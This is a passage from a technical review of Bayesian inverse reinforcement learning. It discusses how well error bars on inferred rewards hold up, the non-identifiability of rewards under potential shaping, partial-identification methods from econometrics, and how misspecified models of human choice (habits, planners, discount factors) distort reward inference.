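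For example, suppose an action has a value of 2 ± 1 and always leads to a state with two actions, whose values are independent and both 0 ± 1. The larger of the two has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. With γ = 0.9, the reward has a mean of 2 − 0.9 × 0.56 = 1.49. Its standard deviation is 1.25 if the first action's value is independent of the other two, but 0.69 if it has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. QVIRL therefore needs to model the correlations as well as the individual variances. It adjusts the Gaussian over Q to make the demonstrations probable while keeping the resulting distribution of rewards fairly close to the prior.

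### What the tests of QVIRL measured

Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL and AVRIL with ValueWalk, a sampler that can draw from the true posterior, in 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares each. Each method saw five demonstrations of up to five steps.

| Method | Distance from the sampler's posterior | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Return (random = 0, optimal = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0 | 88.8% | 75.4 |
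| QVIRL | 0.49 | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 1.70 | 52.1% | −22.2 |

AVRIL did this badly even though Bajgar and colleagues had chosen its λ to bring its posterior as close as possible to the sampler's on separate gridworlds. QVIRL was close to the sampler on all three measures but less accurate in the tails. Each method was also used to choose a cautious policy that protects against the worst tenth of rewards in its own posterior. In the worst tenth of the sampler's posterior, the average return was 62 for the sampler's policy and 50 for QVIRL's.

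In active learning, the method chooses the state from which the expert should demonstrate next. QVIRL nearly matched the sampler over 30 such queries in the gridworlds, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, choosing queries with QVIRL worked much better than choosing them at random. Performance on this kind of test depends mainly on which states the method rates as most uncertain, so a method could do well even if all its error bars were half as wide as they should be.

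On Atari games, QVIRL learned from screen images and 20 demonstrations by a trained program. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a leading imitation method that gives no error bars. It also assigned much higher probability than the other methods to the expert's actions in new demonstrations. Neither result tests QVIRL's uncertainty about the reward, and no sampler was available to check that uncertainty against.

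Outside the gridworlds, the width of the posterior also depends on a tuning weight, which sets how much the prior counts relative to the demonstrations. Doubling this weight has roughly the same effect as discarding half the demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues regret having to introduce it, since Bayes' rule alone would have set the balance.

The 90.1% in the table is a measurement of coverage, but under favourable conditions. Bajgar and colleagues drew the true rewards from the same Gaussian that the methods used as their prior, and generated the demonstrations with the same Boltzmann model and the same degree of randomness. An exact posterior then has 90% coverage on average, as we saw earlier, so a figure near 90% shows that the approximation is good, and AVRIL's 52% shows that its approximation is poor. (The sampler's slight shortfall may come from a small mismatch, since the designers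 made the tenth of squares with the highest rewards end the episode, a fact the prior ignores.)

Reporting the prior and ignoring the demonstrations would also give 90% coverage in this test. The average log density of the true rewards helps to show whether the posterior is more informative than the prior, because it is higher when intervals are narrow but still correct. QVIRL scored −2.44. If the spread of 3 in the prior is a standard deviation and the figure is an average per square, the prior alone would score −2.52. The difference would mean that QVIRL's error bars are only about 8% narrower than the prior's, which is plausible when the demonstrations visit at most 25 of the 64 squares.

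As with the quiet street, coverage can fall when the prior is wrong. In the example of the single bus or bicycle ride, if the spread of commuters' true gaps is twice that of the prior, the exact 95% intervals contain the true gap only 71% of the time, even though the choice model is correct. Comparing the intervals with a sampler's would not reveal the problem, because the sampler would use the same prior.

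Among these studies, only Bajgar and colleagues report coverage, and none measures it for a real person's values. Levine and colleagues used human drivers and a known task reward, but their method gave no error bars. Chan and van der Schaar's method produced error bars for real doctors, but these could not be checked because there was no record of what the doctors valued.

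## What the posterior says about parts of the reward that no behaviour reveals

A Gaussian prior on the reward function gives every reward an error bar, even in directions that behaviour does not identify. The likelihood is flat in those directions, so the error bars there must come from the prior, however many choices we observe. To see how, we can split the reward function into the part that behaviour identifies and the part that it does not.

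Let φ be the part of the reward function that unlimited behaviour would determine, such as the difference in value between the bus and the bicycle. Let ψ be the rest, such as the general level of both values. The data y depend on the reward only through φ, so

p(y | φ, ψ) = p(y | φ)

We can write any prior as p(φ) p(ψ | φ), and Bayes' rule then gives

p(φ, ψ | y) ∝ p(y | φ) p(φ) p(ψ | φ)

The first two factors on the right combine into the posterior of φ. The data do not appear in the third, so

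p(φ, ψ | y) = p(φ | y) p(ψ | φ)

The data therefore leave the distribution of ψ given φ unchanged, however many choices they include. As the number of observed choices grows, the posterior of φ concentrates around the true value φ₀, and the posterior of ψ converges to p(ψ | φ₀), whose width is set by the analyst's prior.

Poirier (1998) summed this up in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* as "no Bayesian free lunch". A proper prior, whose total probability is 1, always makes the analysis possible, but for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. With an improper prior, such as one that is flat over all numbers, the posterior may not be a probability distribution.

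In the ordinary inverse problems above, the forward map was injective, so there was no ψ and even a bad prior eventually lost its influence. A Boltzmann chooser's policy leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward. With 1,000 states, a Gaussian prior on the reward therefore contributes a 1,000-dimensional distribution that stays the same however much behaviour we observe in that environment.

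### An option nobody has offered

Suppose a person chooses between A and B many times, following the Boltzmann model with λ = 1. They pick A 88% of the time, and the record is so long that we can treat the difference u(A) − u(B) = 2 as exact. Nobody has offered them a third option, C. Only differences in value affect choices, so we can set the value of C to 0. Does the person prefer A to C?

Take independent Gaussian priors for u(A) and u(B), with means of zero and variances v_A and v_B. Once we know that the difference is 2, u(A) is Gaussian with

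mean = 2v_A / (v_A + v_B)

variance = v_A v_B / (v_A + v_B)

The table gives the results for three choices of the variances, with one standard deviation after each ± sign.

| Prior variances of A and B | u(A) | u(B) | Probability that A beats C | u(A) + u(B) before the data | u(A) + u(B) after the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.40 ± 0.89 | −1.60 ± 0.89 | 0.67 | 0 ± 2.24 | −1.20 ± 1.79 |
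| 1 and 1 | 1.00 ± 0.71 | −1.00 ± 0.71 | 0.92 | 0 ± 1.41 | 0 ± 1.41 |
| 4 and 1 | 1.60 ± 0.89 | −0.40 ± 0.89 | 0.96 | 0 ± 2.24 | 1.20 ± 1.79 |

All three priors started with a probability of 0.5 that A beats C, and all three fit the record perfectly. Their posteriors differ because the difference of 2 between A and B could mean that A is better than expected or that B is worse, and most of the adjustment falls on the option with the larger prior variance. The data show that A beats B, but an analyst who reports "96% sure that A beats C" is also relying on an assumption about whether A or B was more uncertain to begin with.

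Learning about an identified quantity also shifts beliefs about an unidentified one if the prior makes the second depend on the first, as Florens and Simoni (2021) explain in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*. This explains why the last two columns look like a counterexample to Poirier. The sum u(A) + u(B) is unidentified, since adding 5 to both values changes no choice, but with unequal prior variances its mean moves away from zero and its variance falls by 36%. The prior covariance between the sum and the difference is v_A − v_B, which is zero only when the variances are equal. The combination u(A)/v_A + u(B)/v_B keeps its prior exactly. In the first row it is proportional to 4u(A) + u(B), which is 0 ± 4.47 both before and after the data.

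This weakens a check that worked for the three meters, where comparing each posterior with its prior revealed the broken meter. The prior in that example treated the three quantities as independent. Most kernels would link identified and unidentified quantities. An unidentified reward can then have a posterior much narrower than its prior, and an analyst could easily mistake the narrowing for evidence.

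Sometimes it is reasonable to rely on the prior for this. If surveys had shown that people differ little in how much they like A and a lot in how much they like B, someone who strongly prefers A to B probably does dislike B. But the evidence about C then comes from the surveys, so the conclusion is only as reliable as they are.

### Credible sets inside the identified set

In this example the identified set for u(A) is the whole number line, because any value fits if u(B) is 2 lower. The 95% credible interval under the equal-variance prior runs from −0.39 to 2.39. It excludes the true value for a person with u(A) = 3 and u(B) = 1, and recording more choices would not change that. A person with u(A) = 2 and u(B) = 0 behaves in exactly the same way, but the interval always contains their true value. With unlimited data, coverage for any one person is therefore either 0% or 100%. The 95% holds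 only as an average over people with this gap whose values follow the prior.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) gives a general large-sample comparison of credible sets and confidence sets. The credible set here is the smallest set that holds a given share of the posterior probability, while a confidence set must have the stated coverage whatever the true parameter value is. The credible set leaves out parts of the estimated identified set, and the confidence set extends beyond its edges.

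Both effects appear if we assume that all values lie between −3 and 3. Since u(B) is at least −3, u(A) is at least −1, so the identified set for u(A) runs from −1 to 3. With uniform priors on u(A) and u(B), the posterior of u(A) is uniform over this range, and its central 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 2.9. A person with u(A) = 2.95 stays outside that interval however many more choices we observe. A confidence interval must cover that person too and allow for error in the estimated difference. After 1,000 choices the standard error of the difference is about 0.10, so the confidence interval would run from about −1.16 to 3, the assumed upper limit.

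The credible set is too small by the coverage standard, but it is coherent because it correctly describes what someone with this prior should believe. Moon and Schorfheide recommend that Bayesians continue to report it, alongside an estimate of the identified set and information about the conditional prior p(ψ | φ), so that readers can tell how much of the result came from the identified set and how much from the conditional prior.

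*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2018) extends the result to analyses that use only some average features of the data instead of a full likelihood. The limiting posterior is again related to the prior cut off at the edges of the identified set. Estimating that set and restricting the prior to it therefore gives a quick preview of the posterior without sampling.

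### Error bars on a representative reward

A recent paper applies the Tikhonov argument directly to rewards, and it shows how easily the conditional prior can pass for a measurement. Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Boltzmann model. As we saw, a policy π is then compatible with every reward of the form

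f_v(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v can be any function of the state. Their method first estimates the policy from N recorded steps by penalised maximum likelihood. It then picks the v that minimises a weighted average of f_v(s, a)². In other words, of all the rewards that explain the estimated policy, it returns the smallest one, which they call the least-squares reward. If the equations for v are nearly singular, they suggest adding a ridge penalty on v.

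The choice between A and B has one state and two actions. The rewards that fit the choices are −0.13 + c for A and −2.13 + c for B, where c can be any number. With equal weights, the method sets c to 1.13 and returns rewards of 1 and −1, but rewards of 5 and 3 would explain the choices just as well.

Among their extensions, Belomestny and colleagues give this method a Bayesian interpretation. They define a residual

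ε(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

and assume that it is Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance W⁻¹, where W contains the weights. They also give v a Gaussian prior with inverse covariance Λ. The ridge solution is then the MAP estimate, as in the Tikhonov case, and the posterior of v is Gaussian with covariance

(BᵀWB + Λ)⁻¹

where B is the matrix that turns v(s) into v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′). Carried over to the reward, they write, these covariances give "uncertainty bars on the recovered reward".

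The algebra is correct, but the residual here is the reward itself, since its formula is identical to the one for f_v. In the Tikhonov derivation, the residual was y − Ku, the error of a measuring instrument. Assuming that the residual here is Gaussian around zero means assuming that the person's rewards are Gaussian around zero, which is a prior, though it enters the calculation in the place of a likelihood. With a completely flat prior on v, the error bars should be infinite, because behaviour does not restrict v at all. They are finite only because the supposed noise model acts as a prior.

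We can even work out which prior it is. Suppose we openly give all the rewards independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variances 1/w(s, a), and then learn the policy exactly. Only v remains unknown. For a given policy f_v is linear in v, so the density of v given the policy is proportional to

exp(−½ Σ w(s, a) f_v(s, a)²)

This is the posterior that Belomestny and colleagues obtain with a flat prior on v. Their error bars therefore come entirely from the factor p(ψ | φ), which data never change. For A and B, weights of 1 and 1 give the reward of A as 1.00 ± 0.71 (second row of the earlier table), and weights of 1 and ¼ give 0.40 ± 0.89 (first row).

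The covariance formula contains the discount factor, the transition probabilities, the weights and the prior on v, but not the sample size N, so ten choices and ten million choices give the same error bars. The formula treats the estimated policy as exact and therefore omits sampling error, the one kind of uncertainty that more data would reduce. In the A and B example this omission hardly matters, since including sampling error after 100 choices would raise the standard deviation only from 0.71 to 0.72. The weights matter much more. With a flat prior on v, multiplying them all by 100 leaves the estimated reward unchanged but makes the error bars ten times narrower. In the paper, the weights come from a probability distribution over states and actions, which sets how much each pair counts in the fit and does not reflect how large anyone's rewards are.

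The paper's main theorem is sound, and it bounds the distance between the estimated reward and the least-squares reward. When the action values are smooth functions of d features, with smoothness β, the squared distance falls roughly as N^(−2β/(2β+d)), and Belomestny and colleagues show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. But the least-squares reward is only the chosen representative, so if a person's actual rewards for A and B are 5 and 3, the estimate converges to 1 and −1. The paper makes this clear by presenting shaping invariance before it defines the estimator, but a reader who skips to the error bars could still think they describe the distance to the person's actual rewards.

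Picking one reward to represent each family is fine if the choice is treated as a convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also finds that the likelihood is flat along the shaping directions, and adds a normalisation that selects one reward from each family. Error bars around that reward make sense if they describe how precisely the data determine it. For A and B, a suitable error bar would be half the standard error of the difference, which is 0.15 after 100 choices and 0.0015 after a million.

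### What the prior cannot distort

Many questions about a reward function don't involve ψ. Florens and Simoni formally define a quantity as identified if any two values of the unknown that produce the same distribution of data also give the same value of that quantity. The difference u(A) − u(B) is identified in this sense. After 1,000 choices, its posterior is 2.0 ± 0.1 under all three priors in the table, so anyone who only needs to know whether this person prefers A or B can ignore the problem with C.

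The most useful quantities of this kind are comparisons between policies, where potential shaping cancels out. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that shaping terms are the only rewards under which no action has an advantage over the average action, whatever policy the person follows. So if the Boltzmann model is correct and we know λ, the posterior for the difference in value between two policies concentrates on the true difference. The least-squares reward then ranks policies as well as the true one in the environment where the data came from.

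This is a strong defence of Bayesian reward inference, because people often want it only to rank policies. Bajgar and colleagues, for example, value the posterior because it helps them find policies that are robust to uncertainty and decide where to collect more demonstrations. If a policy will run in the original environment, arbitrary error bars along the shaping directions don't matter.

Suppose a program collects demonstrations by offering only A and B, and keeps asking until the posterior variance of u(A) is small. Under the equal-variance prior, that variance never falls below 0.5, so the program could repeat the same question indefinitely. It would stop if its stopping rule depended instead on the uncertainty in the difference between policies.

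The defence does not extend to policies that lead to situations the person never reaches, and it covers only the original environment. Suppose we know exactly how the person who is indifferent between two towns behaves at a discount factor of 0.9. Independent Gaussian priors with standard deviation 1 on the four rewards leave a standard deviation of 0.74 for the difference in potential between the towns. If we use this posterior to predict the person's behaviour at a discount factor of 0.5, the 95% interval for the share of days that end in town 2 runs from 36% to 64%. With a prior standard deviation of 10, it runs from 0.3% to 99.7%. Both intervals contain the true share of 50%. The first looks fairly informative, but it is narrower only because the prior standard deviation was set to 1 instead of 10.

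### Reporting the set and varying the prior

Economists have dealt with this problem for decades, because their models often don't determine the quantities they want to know. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) surveys an approach in which the analyst starts with the set of values that the data alone allow, then adds assumptions step by step and reports how each one affects the set. For the person who prefers A to B by 2, this might look as follows.

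| Assumptions so far | Possible values of u(A) | Does A beat C? |
|---|---|---|
| The choice model and the data | Any number | Undetermined |
| All values lie between −3 and 3 | −1 to 3 | Undetermined |
| B is at least as good as C | 2 to 3 | Yes |

The last line gives a definite answer that assumes B is at least as good as C, so a reader who doubts that assumption knows to disregard the answer. A posterior probability of 0.92 doesn't show the reader which assumption to question.

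A Bayesian can do something similar while keeping the posterior for φ. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, keep a single prior for the identified part but allow every possible distribution over the identified set in place of p(ψ | φ). This produces a class of posteriors, which they summarise by its extremes. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) calls a class of priors built this way the "full ambiguity set".

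The calculation is simple when the identified set is an interval. *Sign Restrictions and Supply-demand Decompositions of Inflation* (2026) sets it out for a model of prices:

1. Draw a value of φ from its posterior and compute the two ends of the identified set. Repeat this many times.
2. Average the lower ends and the upper ends separately. The two averages enclose every posterior mean that the class allows.
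3. For a robust 95% credible interval, take the 2.5% quantile of the lower ends and the 97.5% quantile of the upper ends. Every posterior in the class gives this interval a probability of at least 95%.

Suppose that values in our example are limited to between −3 and 3 and that we have recorded 1,000 choices. The possible posterior means of u(A) then run from −1 to 3, and the robust interval runs from −1.19 to 3. With 100,000 choices, the interval would start at −1.02. More data shrink the sampling error but leave the rest of the width unchanged, as they should for an error bar on this quantity.

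Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that the range of posterior means converges to the true identified set and that the robust region covers that set with the correct probability in the limit. If the identified set is not convex, meaning that it has gaps or dents, these results apply instead to the smallest convex set that contains it. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) similarly shows, by a different method, that a credible set for the whole identified set needs no prior over the values inside it and agrees with a confidence set in large samples, while a credible set for the parameter itself remains too small.

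Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, apply this to modelling choices, a problem close to reward inference. They also use Gaussian processes, but put the prior on the choice probabilities instead of the utilities. The prior's influence fades because, with enough data, the choice probabilities can be determined. Each posterior draw of the probabilities gives an identified set for the utilities, and the posterior over these sets concentrates on the true one if the model is correct. The Gaussian-process methods of the previous section put the prior on the reward itself, so part of the prior's influence remains however much data is collected.

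### The cost in width

Robust bounds may be too wide to be useful. After 1,000 choices, the robust interval for u(A) is 4.2 wide, compared with 2.8 for the Gaussian prior with equal variances. It is finite only because we limited the values to between −3 and 3. Without such limits, both the identified set along a shaping direction and the robust interval are infinitely wide. With or without the limits, the probability that A is better than C can be anything from 0 to 1.

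An analyst can get a narrower range of answers by varying the prior over a smaller class. If we keep independent Gaussians with means of zero but let each variance vary between 1 and 4, the probability that A beats C lies between 0.67 and 0.96. If each prior mean can also vary between −1 and 1, the range grows to between 0.25 and 0.998. The increase shows how much the apparent agreement among the first set of priors depended on centring them all at zero. Neither range bounds the truth, because both depend on the analyst's choice of class.

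We can still make a decision when the identified set is wide. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) chooses policies by their worst expected loss over the full class of priors. This equals the worst loss within the identified set, averaged over the posterior of φ, so the rule is practical to compute. Suppose we must pick A or C for the person, and u(A) lies between −1 and 3. Picking A leaves them at most 1 worse off than the better option would, and picking C leaves them at most 3 worse off. A rule that minimises this worst-case regret picks A, even though the probability that A is better could be anything. Any symmetric limits on the values lead to the same choice, but limits of −10 and 3 would reverse it.

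How much width matters in practice varies. In *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions*, Read and Zhu (2026) study models that economists use to separate, for example, supply shocks from demand shocks. They cite several applications in which robust methods showed that much of the apparent information in the posterior came from the conditional prior. They also revisited an oil market model from Antolín-Díaz and Rubio-Ramírez (2018), and its conclusions were broadly the same for every conditional prior. That model has a rich set of restrictions, drawn from economic theory and from historical accounts of particular months, such as August 1990, when oil production was unexpectedly disrupted. Nobody has comparable outside facts about one person's reward function.

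The posterior also widens under weaker assumptions about how people choose. In *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Norets and Shimizu (2023) use the economists' version of the Boltzmann chooser, but let the random shocks follow an unknown distribution instead of the standard one. The utilities are then only set-identified. In a model of when people see a doctor or miss work, relaxing this assumption increased the uncertainty about both the utilities and the predictions for new circumstances.

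### Feasible reward sets

In machine learning, the counterpart of the identified set is the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal. It uses no prior and assigns no probabilities to its members. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several imperfect demonstrators. For each one, the analyst declares an upper limit, ε, on how much value the demonstrator loses compared with the best possible plan. Each limit becomes a set of linear constraints, and the rewards that satisfy them all form the feasible set. The rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes their scale by convention.

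If we set ε to 0.05 for the person who chose A 88% of the time, we assume they lose at most 0.05 in expected reward by not always choosing the better option. If A is better than B, they lose 0.12 times the difference in reward by sometimes choosing B. If B is better, they lose 0.88 times the difference. The reward of A minus the reward of B must therefore lie between −0.06 and 0.42, so either option could be the better one. A second demonstrator who chooses A 95% of the time, with an ε of 0.02, narrows the range to between −0.02 and 0.40.

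Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set strictly shrinks if the new demonstrator's ε is smaller than the share of time they spend on state–action pairs no earlier demonstrator visited, divided by the number of pairs already visited. If earlier demonstrators covered 100 pairs and the new one spends 20% of their time on new pairs, an ε below 0.002 is enough. Kim and colleagues also bound the distance between the feasible set and the rewards that fit a perfect demonstrator. The bound is small if a mixture of the demonstrators comes close to perfect behaviour, and another version requires only enough variety in their behaviour. In some constructed cases, the bound becomes arbitrarily small while maximum entropy and ranking methods stay wrong by a fixed amount.

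The constant reward always stays in the set, because it makes every demonstrator optimal. A program that searches for any feasible reward may return this one, so Kim and colleagues add further criteria for selecting a reward, which again means choosing a representative. The guarantees also depend on the declared values of ε. If the true difference between A and B were 0.8, the first person would lose about 0.095, so declaring ε = 0.05 would exclude their real reward. Later data could not restore it, because new demonstrators only remove rewards from the set.

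## What happens when the model of human choice is wrong

A posterior can exclude the person's real reward, just as a feasible set can when ε is too small. One cause is misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed forward map and the process that produced the data. The Boltzmann model is almost certainly misspecified, because people act from habit, misjudge probabilities and look only a few steps ahead, and the model includes none of this.

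### Where the posterior goes

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that under a wrong model the posterior gathers around the parameter values with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. For a choice between A and B, let p be the true probability of A and q the model's probability. The divergence is

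p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the average log likelihood the model loses per choice by using q instead of p. The posterior therefore concentrates on the value that best predicts the data, which may be far from the value the analyst wants to know.

In 2012 Kleijn and van der Vaart added a Bernstein–von Mises theorem for wrong models with finitely many parameters. For large n, the posterior is close to a Gaussian with covariance V⁻¹/n, where V is the curvature of the divergence at its minimum. Over repeated data sets, however, the maximum likelihood estimate at its centre scatters with covariance

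V⁻¹MV⁻¹/n

where M is the covariance of the log likelihood's gradient for one observation. If the model is correct, M equals V and the two covariances agree. If it is wrong, they can differ, and then the credible set has the wrong size even as a statement about the best-fitting value.

Sometimes a wrong model misstates only the size of the posterior uncertainty. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) studies a Gaussian model used in place of a more complicated one. The true parameter still minimises the divergence between the model and the true distribution, so the posterior concentrates around it at the usual rate, but its credible sets need not match confidence sets even in the limit. A wrong model of human choice will usually also move the minimum away from the true parameter.

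### A habit that looks like a preference

Suppose a person's reward for A is 0.5 lower than for B. If they always followed the Boltzmann model with λ = 1, they would choose A 37.8% of the time. But 40% of the time they take A from habit, without considering B, so they take A with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.378 = 0.627. An analyst who assumes the Boltzmann model infers a gap of log(0.627/0.373) = 0.52 in favour of A.

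After 10,000 choices the posterior standard deviation is 0.02, so the analyst is practically certain that the person prefers A. The true gap lies 49 standard deviations from the estimate, which makes the squared bias about 2,400 times the variance. *Accuracy of Gaussian approximation in nonparametric Bernstein – von Mises Theorem* (2019) warns that credible sets become unreliable once the squared bias exceeds the variance.

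A longer record overcame a bad prior in the quiet street example, but here it makes the inference worse. With 10 choices, a typical 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.8 and contains the true gap. With 100, it runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 and excludes both the true gap and zero.

The analyst can't detect the error from the overall choice rate, because the Boltzmann model reproduces the 62.7% exactly and will go on predicting it correctly. The posterior spread also matches the scatter of the estimate around 0.52, as long as the habit occurs independently at each choice. If the person instead chooses once a day and follows the habit for whole weeks, in 40% of weeks, the estimate scatters 1.8 times as widely as the posterior implies. The 95% interval then contains 0.52, which is itself the wrong answer, only 71% of the time.

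Not every habit does this much damage. One that operates 10% of the time reverses the sign only if the person prefers B by less than 0.22. Reversing a gap of 0.5 takes a habit of about 20%. But the analyst would have to know how strong the habit is, and the same 62.7% fits many combinations:

| How often the person takes A from habit | Value of A minus value of B |
|---|---|
| Never | +0.52 |
| 20% of the time | +0.13 |
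| 40% of the time | −0.50 |
| 60% of the time | −2.65 |

An analyst who includes this uncertainty in the model gets a less overconfident answer. Suppose they give habits of 0, 20% and 40% equal prior probability, with a standard Gaussian prior on the gap. After unlimited data, the probability that the person prefers A is 0.58 instead of nearly 1. More choices of the same kind would not change this probability, because the strength of the habit is another direction that they cannot identify.

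### Any reward fits any behaviour

Each row of the table combines a reward with an account of how the person turns rewards into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call such an account a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and the pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the analyst knows the person's policy and environment completely, so there is no sampling error.

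Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward, some planner turns that reward into π. The planner that ignores the reward and always returns π proves this. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward. Observing the person in a second environment helped against potential shaping, but it need not help here, since a planner can also prescribe whatever the person does there.

Suppose an analyst has a finite list of candidate rewards and policies, and considers every planner equally probable, whatever the reward. Each reward then produces the observed policy with the same probability, so the posterior over rewards equals the prior.

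Armstrong and Mindermann also use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to limit how well a machine could do in this state of ignorance. For any policy the machine follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. For example, if A and B can each be worth anything from −1 to 1, choosing either one risks a loss of 2, and tossing a coin still risks an expected loss of 1.

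People who study human behaviour don't give serious weight to a planner that ignores the reward. The usual way to exclude such contrived hypotheses is to prefer simple ones, which is a form of regularisation that penalises program length instead of squared size. The more surprising part of the paper is its explanation of why this fails.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Three pairs fit any policy π:

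- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always returns π.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Given a program for π, each of the three degenerate pairs takes only a few more lines. No compatible pair can be much shorter than π itself, because running the planner on the reward produces π, so the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length. A sensible pair (p, R) also has a mirror image, in which the person has the reward −R and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. A simplicity prior cannot separate the two, because the mirror image adds only two minus signs.

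Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is itself much longer than the minimum, because a realistic planner needs so much detail. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner would have to include such differences for each person. It would also have to specify what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier judgements. The argument is persuasive but not a proof, and the mirror-image problem doesn't depend on the conjecture.

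The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the true pair and every other pair takes an enormously long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as changing a sign or finding a maximum take short programs. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

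In ordinary prediction, the choice of description language hardly matters in the long run. A typical simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so a language that makes the true hypothesis ten bits longer lowers its prior probability by a factor of about 1,000, and enough data will overcome that. But compatible pairs of reward function and choice model all predict the same behaviour, so more data can't change their relative probabilities. An analyst could choose a language that makes sensible pairs short, but would first have to decide which pairs are sensible.

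Adjusting the measure of complexity doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs still have low complexity if the measure also counts running time. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't exclude the pair with zero reward, and limiting only the planner's doesn't exclude the other two pairs. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would allow mixtures that use one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest.

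### How much an assumption must say

People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree with each other about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, such as what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The two researchers call these normative assumptions and hope that a minimal set, together with enough data, will determine the rest.

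This is a reasonable reply to the degenerate pairs. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the zero reward and the mirror image. That assumption does not settle the habit example, because all four rows of the table describe a person who chooses sensibly except when a habit takes over.

A more specific assumption does settle it. Suppose that on half the occasions someone pays the person to take A, and the analyst assumes that the payment is worth exactly 1 to them and leaves the habit unchanged. The person takes A 77.3% of the time when paid. In a model without a habit, the best-fitting gap is 0.40, which predicts that they take A 59.8% of the time without the payment and 80.2% with it. With 5,000 paid and 5,000 unpaid choices, an analyst could easily see that neither prediction fits. If the model includes a habit of unknown strength, only a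 habit of 40% and a gap of −0.5 match both observed rates.

But the person might also have no habit, prefer A by 0.52 and value the payment at only 0.71, which fits both rates perfectly too. The analyst gets the right sign only by assuming what the payment is worth to the person, which is itself an assumption about the person's values. It is fairly mild if the payment is money and other evidence shows how the person values money, but behaviour in this experiment cannot support it.

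Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that evidence from inside the decision process might help. In their example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and decides to call rather than fold. She may want to win, and judge from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may have exactly the opposite reward: she wants Bob to win in order to flatter him, and judges from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. If we could see whether her calculation used the cards or Bob's confidence, we could tell the two rewards apart, provided we knew what each part of the calculation represented.

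### Slightly wrong discount factors and probabilities

An analyst may choose the right kind of planner but still get its settings slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove two theorems about this case, again measuring the distance between rewards on their scale from 0 (same ranking of policies) to 1 (opposite ranking), where 0.5 means roughly that the rewards are unrelated.

Theorem 4 covers any choice model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping of the reward, including the Boltzmann model. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the true and inferred rewards holds for every reward. The only condition on the environment is that actions have some effect on what happens next.

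The reason is that a shaping term cancels at only one discount factor, as in the example of the two towns. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 gains 0.2 for every day that ends in town 1, and their reward also contains a shaping term with a potential of x for town 2. The term cancels at 0.9, so the person behaves the same way for every x, and an analyst who assumes 0.89 always draws the same conclusion. But at 0.89 the term adds 0.01x for every day that ends in town 2, which reverses the ranking of the towns once x exceeds 20, so the analyst's conclusion cannot be right for every x.

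With x = 20, the person gains about 18 on moving to town 2 and loses 20 on leaving it, while the preference hidden by these rewards is only 0.2. Few people have rewards like that. Under the independent Gaussian priors with standard deviation 1 that we used for the two towns, the difference in potential has a standard deviation of 0.74, so an error of 0.01 in the discount factor shifts the daily reward by only about 0.007. Like the theorem on close policies, this theorem concerns the worst case. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might rule such cases out, but the analyst must then be sure that the restriction does not exclude the true reward.

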